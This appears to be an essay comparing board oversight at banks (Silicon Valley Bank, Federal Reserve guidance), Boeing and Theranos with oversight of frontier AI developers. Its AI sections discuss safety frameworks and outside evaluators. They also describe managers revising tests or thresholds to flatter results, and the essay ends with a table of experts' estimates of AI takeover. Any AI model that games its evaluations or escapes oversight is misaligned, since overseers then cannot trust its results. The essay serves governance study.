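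Changed outcomes are therefore a better measure than votes. Boards changed or shaped the action on 8.1% of all items, but voted against the chief executive in only 2.5% of decisions. The true figure for changed outcomes may be higher, since minutes omit private conversations and proposals that managers never brought to the board, but it would have to be much higher to change the impression that chief executives made most of the important decisions.

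Boards can hide dismissals more easily than votes. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so, and in at least two cases the board had forced out someone who seemed to leave voluntarily. Earlier researchers who relied on press reports classed about 16% or 17% of departures as forced, which is probably too low. These concealed dismissals are the best evidence that boards exert influence quietly, and they count against the strict form of managerial hegemony. Research on co-opted boards also counts against it, because if directors only ratified decisions, it would hardly matter whether they had joined before or after the chief executive.

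Boivie and colleagues' argument is persuasive as a challenge to the idea that boards can monitor a large company's daily operations, which is how Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016) presents it. Process oversight requires less of directors, but they must still notice trouble soon enough. One of the chief executives forced out by their boards was good at launching projects but bad at running the company, and the operating figures he regularly gave the directors got so bad that he stopped reporting them. Many months passed before the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person and some of them told him so. But the directors did not need to understand the company's operations to see that a regular report had stopped arriving. Someone outside management, with a list of the reports due, could have told them at the next meeting that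 it was missing.

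## Bank boards: the Federal Reserve's finding of overload and the remedies tried

At large American banks, outside examiners from the Federal Reserve already read management's reports and write to the directors about them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the companies that own banks. It also spent several years studying how bank boards work, and its findings bear directly on the sceptics' complaint that directors depend on management for information.

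### What the review found

The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (August 2017) reported the results of a review of what makes boards effective, what hinders them and how they affect the safety of their banks. Staff discussed these questions with independent directors. The review found that boards of large financial institutions had serious trouble with the flow of information, especially in preparing for and taking part in meetings. A board that did not actively manage this flow could be "overwhelmed by the quantity and complexity of information". Directors were also "inherently disadvantaged" in overseeing senior managers, because they relied on those managers for the quality and availability of their information.

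That supports the sceptics, but the Federal Reserve also blamed itself. Twenty-seven of the guidance letters it had sent banks over the years contained more than 170 separate expectations of boards. They covered matters as specific as farm loans, energy loans, outsourcing and the disposal of problem assets. Some assigned duties jointly to "the board and senior management" without separating their roles, and one, on banks' investments in other companies, drew directors into day-to-day operations. Boards were spending significant time on such tasks, possibly at the expense of setting strategy, deciding how much risk to take and holding managers to account.

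Technical difficulty was therefore only part of the problem, since a regulator can remove some of the overload by asking less of directors. The count of 170 expectations does not depend on directors' complaints, which call for some skepticism because directors have an interest in saying that a regulator asks too much of them. An AI developer's board could become overloaded in the same way if every new law, accord and internal policy adds another document for directors to approve.

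### The narrowed task

The Federal Reserve issued the final version, *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (SR 21-3), in February 2021. Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021) describes it as part of a multi-year effort by Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, to revise what supervisors expect of boards. The guidance covers American bank and savings and loan holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, up from $50 billion in the proposal, and other financial companies the government has designated as systemically important. It exempts the American holding companies of foreign banks.

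The guidance lists five attributes of an effective board, each with examples of what directors do.

1. They set a clear strategy and a matching risk appetite, meaning the total level and types of risk the firm will accept. The risk appetite must be detailed enough for the chief risk officer to turn it into limits. Before the firm enters a new business, directors check whether its risk management can cope.
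2. They tell senior managers what information the board needs. Directors judge whether their papers are good enough, demand better ones if not, and help set the agenda. They also look for information between meetings, including from staff below the chief executive's direct reports.
3. They hold senior managers accountable. Directors challenge recommendations when the information is incomplete, ask about weaknesses that persist, review whistleblower reports, and take the handling of risk into account when they set pay.
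4. They protect the independence of risk managers and internal auditors. Board committees talk directly to the heads of both functions, check their budgets and staffing, and act if the business side ignores or pressures them.
5. They keep the board itself capable. They choose new directors for their skills, availability and freedom from conflicts, hire outside advisers when necessary, and review how well the board and its committees perform.

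Almost all of this is process oversight. A director doesn't need to know how to value a bond to ask whether the chief risk officer has enough staff. The second attribute, which addresses directors' dependence on management, is the hardest to put into practice because directors have to suspect that something is missing before they can ask for it. Directors also still have a large job. They approve the capital plan, the audit plan, the plans for surviving a crisis, the main risk policies and the pay programme, although they may work from summaries.

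The Federal Reserve explained in its cover letter that examiners use the guidance to inform a large bank's Governance and Controls rating. They do not grade the board separately. The bank's two other ratings cover capital and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it).

On the same day, the Federal Reserve (2021) announced that it had revised twelve of the 27 older letters, made nine inactive and kept six unchanged. The revisions brought the letters into line with its new description of a board's job. The Federal Reserve also told banks to stop relying on its examination manuals to learn what supervisors expected of directors, since the manuals still contained some of the old material.

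### The European remedy: more time

Britain and the European Union instead asked directors for more time. After the 2008 crisis, the British government commissioned Sir David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to review how banks were governed. His final report, in November 2009, recommended that major banks write a minimum commitment of 30 to 36 days a year into the appointment letters of several of their non-executive directors. Walker recommended that the chair give about two-thirds of a working week. He also wanted a board risk committee separate from the audit committee, and dedicated support for directors who needed advice beyond the usual board papers.

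Since July 2014, the European Union has limited the outside commitments of directors at significant banks. Its Capital Requirements Directive allows them to hold at most four non-executive board seats in total, or one executive seat and two non-executive ones. Seats within the same corporate group count as one, seats at mainly non-commercial organisations do not count, and a national regulator can allow one more.

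Neither demand looks severe today. At eight hours a day, Walker's minimum is 240 to 288 hours a year, slightly less than American directors now report on average. The European limit allows a director four seats, which is still enough to count as busy in most of the research. These rules exclude the most overcommitted people but do not make a directorship anyone's main job.

The American and European remedies are compatible, since a board could have fewer duties and spend more hours on each. Their results are hard to compare because regulators also changed banks' capital and liquidity rules and their supervision over the same period. Both remedies leave directors dependent on managers for most of what they know, and a well-documented bank failure in 2023 shows how much that dependence can matter.

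### What Silicon Valley Bank's board knew

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their cash. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its 2023 review of the bank's failure, the bank grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of the new money was in deposits too large for government insurance to cover, and the bank put much of it into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began withdrawing cash. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling securities and raising capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed the bank.

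In his cover letter to the review, Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and said the directors had failed to oversee senior managers and hold them accountable (Federal Reserve (2023)). The review found that the full board had not received adequate information. Another part of the review, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, gives the details, which concern two risks.

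The first was the risk from changing interest rates, which the bank measured in two ways. It estimated how its interest income would change over about a year. It also calculated its economic value of equity, which is the present value of everything it owned minus the present value of everything it owed, and recalculated this for higher or lower interest rates. The second measure captured long-term losses that the first missed.

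It also depended heavily on an assumption about depositors. Suppose a bank has $100 in bonds and $90 in deposits, so its equity is $10. If each one-point rise in interest rates cuts the value of the bonds by 6%, a two-point rise costs the bank $12, more than its equity. But if managers assume that depositors will leave their money in low-interest accounts for years, the deposits become cheaper funding as rates rise, and the model lowers their present value. At 4% a point, that takes $7.20 off the bank's debts, so the same bonds and deposits leave equity of $5.20 instead of minus $2.

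Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its limit on the second measure for years. In March 2022 its managers began to remove hedges against rising rates. In April they assumed that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the reported risk, but the Federal Reserve considered the assumption poorly supported. The board's risk appetite statement included only the income measure, tested only against a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. The reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew about the breaches, although its risk committee received reports of them.

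The second risk was that the bank would run out of cash. In mid-2022 it introduced a new stress test, an estimate of how it would fare if customers withdrew money quickly. The test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days by the end of August, and about $23 billion over 90 days by the end of September. Managers started arranging more funding, but in October they also changed two of the test's assumptions. One change cut the estimated 30-day need by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. Managers did not give the board its first substantive report that year on the loss of deposits until November, four months before the collapse. The board papers for January and February 2023 were more detailed but showed no sign that directors were thinking harder about the restructuring that the bank would announce in March.

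The directors also had outside warnings. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2020) sent them an examination report and asked each to sign a page confirming they had reviewed it. A ratings letter with the same date criticised the risk function as immature and without enough authority, tools or resources. But the letter rated management satisfactory and the report required no reply, so a director could reasonably have concluded that nothing was urgent.

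The examiners were much blunter on 31 May 2022, when they issued three orders for immediate correction, including one for what they found to be the board's inadequate oversight of risk management. They had also told the incoming chair that the board lacked experience of large banks. In August they cut the Governance and Controls rating to "Deficient-1", the second-lowest grade. The chief risk officer had left in April, and the bank did not fill the post until December.

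### Did the narrowed task fail?

Silicon Valley Bank's directors did badly at the job SR 21-3 describes, including parts that need no specialist knowledge. Any director could have asked which limits the bank was exceeding and for how long. When a reported risk fell, they could have asked whether the bank had sold something or changed how it calculated the risk. They could also have asked why a bank of that size had been without a chief risk officer for eight months.

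The board chose the wrong measure for its risk appetite, a mistake that people with experience of large banks would have been less likely to make. That counts against filling a board with generalists. But the choice of measure does not explain how the risk committee responded to the reports of breaches it received. Its members either did not understand the reports or accepted management's reassurance. More hours would have helped only if they had used them to press for an answer.

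Outside advice did not solve the board's problems either. In 2020 the bank hired consultants to compare its risk management with the standards for larger banks and help close the gaps. Directors, managers and the chief risk officer all believed the resulting programme was working until examiners began finding faults with it in late 2021. The consultants had helped design the programme and carry it out, so they were poorly placed to tell the directors it was failing.

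The case is a limited test of the guidance because the bank only came under large-bank supervision in 2021, when many of its weaknesses were already in place. The regime did succeed in diagnosing a poor board, as examiners identified the problem more than nine months before the bank collapsed. But they then gave the bank time to respond, and neither they nor the directors corrected the problem soon enough.

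There are also signs of the overload that the Federal Reserve had described in 2017. According to the 2023 review, the bank's internal papers seemed to focus more on answering supervisors and complying with rules than on managing its actual risks. Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, said in October 2026 that the bank had received 54 formal findings since 2019 and that none addressed its core interest rate and liquidity risks (The Ritz Herald, *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). The issues that the Federal Reserve listed as still open when the bank failed include information security, outside suppliers, trust services and checks on sanctioned countries.

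Bowman's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 review, which lists six findings on liquidity from November 2021 and one on interest rate risk from November 2022. She may be separating the bank's procedures from its financial position. The review says that in early 2023 supervisors raised concerns about how the bank managed liquidity but not about how much it had. The distinction matters to directors, who could treat a request for a better stress test as a project for next year but would need to meet that week if supervisors warned that the bank may not be able to pay its depositors.

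Federal Reserve staff wrote the 2023 review in less than seven weeks, with the benefit of hindsight, and they were judging their own institution. Bowman has since commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling. Starling's preliminary findings, released in September 2026, put more of the blame on supervisors, who knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Examiners were afraid to act unless they were certain, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

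The new review has critics. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have close links to Quarles, whose deregulation earlier reviews had named as a contributor to the failure. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary report as largely an assessment of three previous government reviews. The review may still add information from the bank's independent directors, several of whom have spoken to Starling, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

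Interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco reserve bank also covered the staff below Silicon Valley Bank's board. According to McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*, one examiner saw "inadequate talent or expertise" among the people who were supposed to check the business side, and another thought a single person might have overseen a whole area of risk. Process oversight cannot work if hardly anybody is available to carry out the process, but headcount is one of the easiest things for a director to check.

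### Does the guidance still stand?

SR 21-3 appears to remain in force. The Federal Reserve has not announced its withdrawal, and the companion letter on the 27 older documents still refers to it. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists no change to it in the regulatory updates for November 2026, though one month's list is weak evidence.

The board guidance has probably lost influence. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) published new principles that direct examiners towards material financial risks. Guynn and Williams (2026), who head its supervision division, went further in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. They told examiners not to focus excessively on processes, procedures and documentation that pose no material risk. Examiners can now issue a formal finding on safety grounds only if they conclude that a problem has done significant financial harm or would create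 a significant probability of it if the bank left it alone. The memo does not mention the board guidance. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also finalised a separate rule that lets a large bank keep its "well managed" status with one Deficient-1 rating if its other two ratings are satisfactory.

These changes could have both weakened and strengthened the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. When examiners downgraded its governance in August 2022, they agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be under threat, so under the new test they might have had to reduce their criticism of the board to a non-binding observation. But examiners who concentrated on financial risk would probably have reacted faster to a $23 billion shortfall. Waiting for visible financial danger is a problem because poor oversight usually comes first and is easier to fix at that stage. Further changes may follow,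 as Bowman has said that work on supervisory ratings continues, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

### How far AI developers resemble banks

Banks and AI developers are most alike in that managers control the flow of information to the board. A company in either industry can also outgrow its controls within two or three years. Silicon Valley Bank's managers twice changed assumptions in ways that made a bad result look better. An AI developer could do something similar by revising a test, or by raising a threshold after a model comes too close to it. Sometimes the revision will be right, because early tests are crude, but a safety committee can still insist that managers report every such change and give the result under both the old and the new method.

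Banks have much more outside help than AI developers. The largest banks have teams of examiners who work on them all year and can see confidential records. AI developers have no government equivalent, though some have recently agreed, voluntarily, to admit outside evaluators. Examiners are not a complete safeguard, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed, and there may soon be fewer of them. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports that Bowman has cut staff and that some examiners took her policies as a signal to go easier on banks. Even so, an outsider wrote to Silicon Valley Bank's directors that their oversight was inadequate, while an AI developer's directors may never receive such a letter.

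Bank directors also have standard measures of capital, liquidity and interest rate risk, which they can set limits on and compare with other banks. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so a safety committee has to rely more on judgement, and managers can more easily argue that a worrying result means little. Bank regulators have not solved this problem for their own industry. They recently clarified that their guidance on checking the models banks use does not apply to generative AI or AI agents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026).

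Finally, decades of loan defaults, interest rate cycles and bank runs give bank directors some idea of what a bad year looks like, although the run on Silicon Valley Bank was far faster than anything in that record. Frontier AI has no comparable history of disasters from which to estimate the next one. There is also a legal procedure for when a bank fails, in which regulators take over and insurance pays many depositors, but nobody can take over a dangerous model in the same way once outsiders have copied it.

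## Boeing: overseeing the safety process instead of the engineering

Bank directors can express most of their risks in dollars, but Boeing's central risk lies in the design and assembly of aircraft, which few outside directors could assess. That makes Boeing a harder test of process oversight. Two of its 737 Max airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Shareholders sued the directors, and the board rebuilt its oversight of safety. Then, in January 2024, a section of fuselage came off another 737 Max in flight.

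### Why a layperson might oversee aircraft safety

A director who cannot read flight software can still find out who checked it, what worried them and whether anyone responded to their concerns. On the process view, this is enough for oversight if four conditions hold.

1. Staff report hazards, and someone records what happens to each report.
2. A qualified person who does not answer to the project's managers checks the evidence.
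3. Serious bad news reaches the directors early enough to act on, by a route that managers cannot block.
4. Nobody loses pay or prospects for causing a delay.

The argument for overseeing the process is that directors have powers engineers lack. Boeing employs thousands of engineers, so one more on the board would add one opinion. But directors set the chief executive's pay, approve budgets and can dismiss people, so they can make it safe for those engineers to object. A good process also catches dangers that nobody anticipated when recruiting directors. A director who had spent a career on flight software might have helped before the 2018 crash, but would have had no special insight into fuselage assembly.

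All four conditions have to hold at once. A reporting line to the board is useless if staff expect to suffer for using it.

### Two boards without a process

Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream and little else, so contaminated food was the risk most likely to ruin it. In 2015 a listeria outbreak from its plants killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, used a shareholder's complaint and the board's minutes to describe what the directors had heard before the outbreak. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the tests, but the minutes show no discussion of them. The only recorded conversation about food safety before the recall was in September 2014, when the vice president of operations told directors that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

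The board met again on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials had told the company that its samples contained listeria, and still did not discuss the problem. Directors first heard of it two days after the company began a limited recall, and they left the response to managers. A month later they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

Blue Bell had safety manuals, an outside laboratory and regular government inspections. A lower court dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was complaining that these controls had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because management ran the controls and the directors had made no arrangement to hear about them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on reports. Strine called food safety "mission critical" for the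 company. But the court still asked only whether the directors had tried to set up a reporting system, not how well one had worked.

Boeing's directors faced a similar complaint. On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery let the claims against them proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that no protocol required managers to report safety problems to the board. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of cases in which judges found that independent directors might be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's core risks.

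According to The D&O Diary (2021), the shareholders also alleged that the directors ignored safety warnings between the two crashes. The lack of a reporting system explains less here, because every director knew that a new aircraft had crashed. They had more than four months to seek an explanation from someone other than the managers responsible for the plane.

Both rulings came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge must accept the plaintiff's specific factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Neither court found that the directors had acted in bad faith. The allegations still carry some weight, because in both cases shareholders had used their legal right to inspect company records before suing. According to K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022), the Boeing case shows how important such records requests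 are for finding the specific facts an oversight claim needs. Any director could have read the same minutes and noticed that safety was missing.

The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million within two months of the ruling. New York's state comptroller, who represented two funds that sued, called it the largest recovery of its kind in Delaware. FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports that the directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. The directors themselves owed nothing under the terms, so the settlement was a weaker warning to careless directors than its size suggests.

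### What Boeing built, and what it paid for

The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, before the settlement. In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the staff who oversee certification from its design engineers and business units. The settlement added a five-year ombudsperson programme to hear employees' safety concerns. According to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs, the settlement also required at least three directors to have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and kept the jobs of chair and chief executive separate.

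Boeing also tied some of its executives' pay to safety. The Aerospace Safety Committee advised on which safety measures to use for bonuses and on how individual executives had performed. An expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, found in its final report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, that product safety made up about 4% of the annual award for 2022. The award came to 116% of target, with product safety contributing five percentage points. An executive with a target bonus of $1 million would have received $1.16 million before any adjustment for individual performance, including $50,000 for product safety.

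Executives also received long-term awards, for which they had to complete a course on the company's safety management system, a condition that rewards attendance. The committee could have changed the total further based on its view of an individual, and the panel noted that the formula might have changed for 2023. But on the 2022 figures, an executive who delayed an aircraft over a safety concern could easily have lost more on the other measures than the safety measure was worth.

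A bigger safety bonus would give managers a reason to discourage hazard reports if it depended on keeping the number of reports low. Managers would have less reason to hide hazards if the bonus instead rewarded them for answering reports promptly or fixing problems that outsiders find.

### The door plug and the expert panel

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a 737 Max 9 mid-flight. Fox Business' *Boeing management, employees had 'disconnect' on safety, panel finds* mentions reports that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory with some bolts missing. If so, preventing the accident required only a reliable way to notice and record unfinished work, not subtle engineering judgement.

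The FAA panel was already at work, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024). Congress had ordered the review in 2020, and the panel's members, from industry and government, began in March 2023. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted over 250 interviews and published 27 findings in February 2024. The findings describe how well Boeing's rebuilt process was working around the time the door plug came off. They cannot establish why it came off, because Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular accidents.

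| What Boeing had put in place | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Speak Up, a channel for reporting concerns | Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports in the safety system |
| Investigations of safety reports | A manager could end up investigating a report from within their own reporting chain |
| Separate supervision for employees who certify aircraft for the FAA | Some had little or no contact with their new supervisors, and retaliation through pay and furlough rankings was still possible |
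| Safety training for all employees | Boeing counted how many people finished the course but did not measure what they had learned |
| A dashboard of safety indicators | Few employees knew about it, and the panel told Boeing to check whether the indicators worked |
| Detailed procedures for product safety decisions | Boeing had no detailed procedures for deciding which business decisions affect safety |

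The finding that drew the most attention was a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety (Koenig, 2024). Employees across disciplines also doubted that the new safety programme would last.

Boeing's board would have passed the test that Blue Bell's failed, because it had a committee, a safety officer and safety measures. Yet the system beneath them did not work as described. Defenders of process oversight can reply that the process was never sound, since most of the panel's criticisms concern breaches of the four conditions. They can also note that the panel credited the reorganisation with reducing opportunities for retaliation. This reply is reasonable, but it cannot excuse every accident, because investigators will nearly always find some flaw in the process afterwards. Process oversight by part-time directors is credible only if the directors could have found such flaws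 before the accident.

Directors could have found several of these flaws by talking to employees, which is how the panel learned much of what it knew. A director could have visited a factory and asked ten inspectors where they would report a missing part and what had happened to their last report. A two-day visit would take 16 of the roughly 118 hours a year that a safety committee member has under the earlier time budget. Directors could also have asked who sets the pay of the people who certify the aircraft.

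Other flaws were harder to see from the boardroom. Boeing's specialists in human factors, the study of how pilots and machines work together, had once set the standard for the industry. The panel found that they had lost influence through reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the relocation of Boeing's headquarters. Decisions like these tend to reach a board as questions of cost or strategy, so a director would have had to suspect a connection with cockpit design before asking about it.

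Adding expertise to the board, the remedy sceptics usually propose, did not fix the reporting channels either. Boeing had agreed to seat at least three directors with relevant knowledge, but its inspectors still worried about speaking up. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

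### The same process at an AI developer

At a frontier developer, process oversight starts with the thresholds in the company's safety framework. Directors can approve these before training begins, when nobody has a launch date to defend, and later need only check that staff followed them. They also need to know when the framework changes. Boeing revised its main safety management manual between 2022 and 2023, and the only description of the changes was "Major Rewrite". A safety committee that received a new framework with that note could not tell whether a threshold had changed. It should insist on a marked-up copy that explains each change and names who proposed it.

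The framework should also name the person who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and anyone who can overrule that person. FAA staff told the panel that the agency's managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled the certifying employees and the FAA team supervising them, without consulting either group. An AI developer could require anyone who overrules its evaluators to write down why and notify the safety committee the same day. The rule would also have to cover business decisions, such as cutting the testing team, bringing forward a launch or giving a model access to outside systems.

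Boeing's experience is also a warning about how employees raise concerns. Its ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, a post that reported to the chief engineer when Boeing created it. Under that arrangement, an employee who thought the chief engineer was wrong would have been complaining to someone two levels below him. An AI evaluator with a serious concern should be able to reach a member of the safety committee directly. To keep the workload manageable for part-time directors, someone outside the product teams could sort the complaints, as long as the committee always sees the number of open reports, the oldest unanswered one and any that concern senior executives. Whoever raised the concern should also learn the outcome, which Boeing's employees often did not.

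Adding a safety item to the chief executive's bonus is not enough to link pay to safety. If executives hold most of their wealth in the company's shares, a bonus worth a few per cent of salary will hardly affect a decision that could change the share price. The board could delay some share awards and reduce them if it later emerges that an executive concealed a test result. The pay of the people who run the tests may matter more. At Boeing, supervisors with authority over the pay and careers of employees who did certification work also took part in the annual audit of that work, which the panel considered a possible conflict. An AI company can avoid this by not letting managers decide the pay and promotion of the evaluators who test their models. Each year, the safety committee could compare the raises and assignments of people who had objected to a release with those of their colleagues.

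### Who checks the measures?

The main objection to process oversight is that everything described so far could work perfectly while the company measures the wrong thing. Silicon Valley Bank's directors set their risk appetite with a measure that missed the bank's largest interest rate losses. An AI developer might test thoroughly for help with cyberattacks and overlook another danger, or report a score that is too low because it prompted the model poorly. Someone has to judge whether the reported measures track the danger, and a director without technical training cannot do that.

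Its defenders answer that independent assurance can supply the missing judgement. Outside specialists examine the tests and tell the board whether to trust them, so directors only have to check that the specialists are competent and free to be critical. The cases support this up to a point. Blue Bell had an outside auditor, but directors heard the result from the executive in charge of the plants. Boeing itself paid the more than 1,000 employees who performed certification tasks for the FAA. Silicon Valley Bank's consultants had helped to build the programme they were reporting on. A layperson could have found these weaknesses by asking who paid the checkers, what they had worked on before and whether the board could speak to them without a manager present.

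The FAA panel shows what better assurance can uncover. Its members had a mandate from Congress and did not depend on Boeing's managers for their conclusions. They found problems at many levels, from how staff reported hazards to the company's top decision-making meetings, which did not consistently include input from pilots. But their review took almost a year, and their report came out seven weeks after the door plug failed. Frontier developers can release several models in a year, so an outside evaluator would need continuous access, including during training.

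AI evaluators would also have less guidance than the panel, which could judge Boeing against an international safety manual and decades of experience with how aircraft fail. An evaluator of a frontier model can confirm that the company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but may not know whether those tests would reveal a new kind of danger.

Directors can partly deal with this by deciding in advance who carries the burden of proof. They might rule that the company will not release a model unless the outside evaluator is satisfied with the tests, and treat "we cannot tell" as a no. Setting such a rule means weighing the drawbacks of delay against the risk of harm, which directors can properly do without being engineers. But if evaluators can never be sure, the rule would block either every release or none, depending on how strict it is. The board would have to choose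 how much doubt to accept, advised by specialists who may disagree.

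## Theranos: when directors must choose between experts

Theranos, a Silicon Valley company, claimed to run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Laboratory staff warned that the technology was unreliable, but the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, insisted that it worked. The directors could not judge the science, and for years they believed Holmes. The case is extreme because she was lying. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) upheld the convictions.

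### What reached the board

Theranos's directors included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry, and Richard Kovacevich, a former head of the bank Wells Fargo, according to MarketBeat's *Former US military leader testifies in Holmes fraud trial* (2021). Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018) also lists Bill Frist, a former Senate majority leader, and James Mattis, a retired general who later became defence secretary. Frist had been a heart surgeon, but none of the six had run a clinical laboratory.

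The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) gives the fullest account of what the staff knew. Prosecutors wrote it to defend the convictions, but they relied mainly on trial testimony and the company's messages. When Theranos began testing patients in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013, it had not validated a single test on any version of its device, and several scientists had resigned over the launch. The device never ran more than 12 types of test on patients. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines and hid this from investors. Erika Cheung, who tested patients' samples, saw the device fail quality checks at alarming rates. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, took his concerns to Holmes and to Sunny Balwani, the company's president and her romantic partner, and resigned in November 2014.

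Those warnings went to the two people with the most reason to suppress them. *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, describes at least two others that reached directors. In 2008, two executives told a director that Holmes's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The board at the time decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked the directors out of it in about two hours and later dismissed both executives. In 2014, Tyler Shultz, an employee, told his grandfather George Shultz, a director, about the failing tests, but George sided with Holmes.

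Mattis's testimony shows how a director could keep believing Elizabeth Holmes's account. He had put $85,000 of his savings into Theranos and received $150,000 a year as a director, according to CBS News. MassDevice's *Former defense chief James Mattis testifies in Elizabeth Holmes federal fraud trial* reports that on a visit he saw the Theranos analyser but none of the competitors' commercial machines. When Carreyrou's articles appeared in 2015, Mattis at first assumed that "an aggressive reporter" had misrepresented the company, according to the George Herald's *US ex-defense secretary testifies in Theranos fraud trial* (2021). Dark Daily reports that he and other directors were surprised to learn that year that Theranos used competitors' machines.

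Mattis could have exposed one of the lies himself, but only if he had heard it. Holmes told investors that the military was using her device to treat soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq. Mattis, who had overseen American operations in the region until March 2013, testified that the military never did this.

A layperson could have exposed other lies with a phone call. Holmes added the logos of Pfizer and another drug company to reports that Theranos had written, and described the reports as independent. Pfizer had found Theranos's work "not believable". After Rosendorff left, the company hired Balwani's dermatologist as laboratory director, and he worked about ten hours in a year. A board member who asked to meet the head of the laboratory would have had good reason to worry.

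This partly supports the process view, but a director first needed some reason to check. Holmes also held a majority of the votes until she gave it up in a 2018 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator (SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018)). Directors who challenged her might have lost their seats, though they could still have resigned and told a regulator why.

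Theranos's directors had an easier problem in one respect than an AI developer's directors do. Anyone could settle the argument over whether its tests worked by comparing Theranos's results with an ordinary laboratory's on the same blood. No such comparison exists for the danger of a model that hasn't been built. The experts who disagree about that danger are also mostly sincere.

### How far AI experts disagree

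In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from 16 November, Christiano put the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was speaking as a private citizen, not as a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board. Eleven days later, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher. The table also includes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, based on a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), and Prakash Narayanan, a commentator and former banker, based on Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*.

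| Who | When in 2026 | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| Christiano | 9 September | The same within three years | 15% |
| Christiano | 16 November | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Greenblatt | August | Some form of AI takeover by 2040 | About 35–40% |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Runaway AI progress driven by better software, within three years | Over 50% |
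| Erdil | 27 November | The same | 10–20% |
| Narayanan | November | "Doom" by 2050 | Zero |

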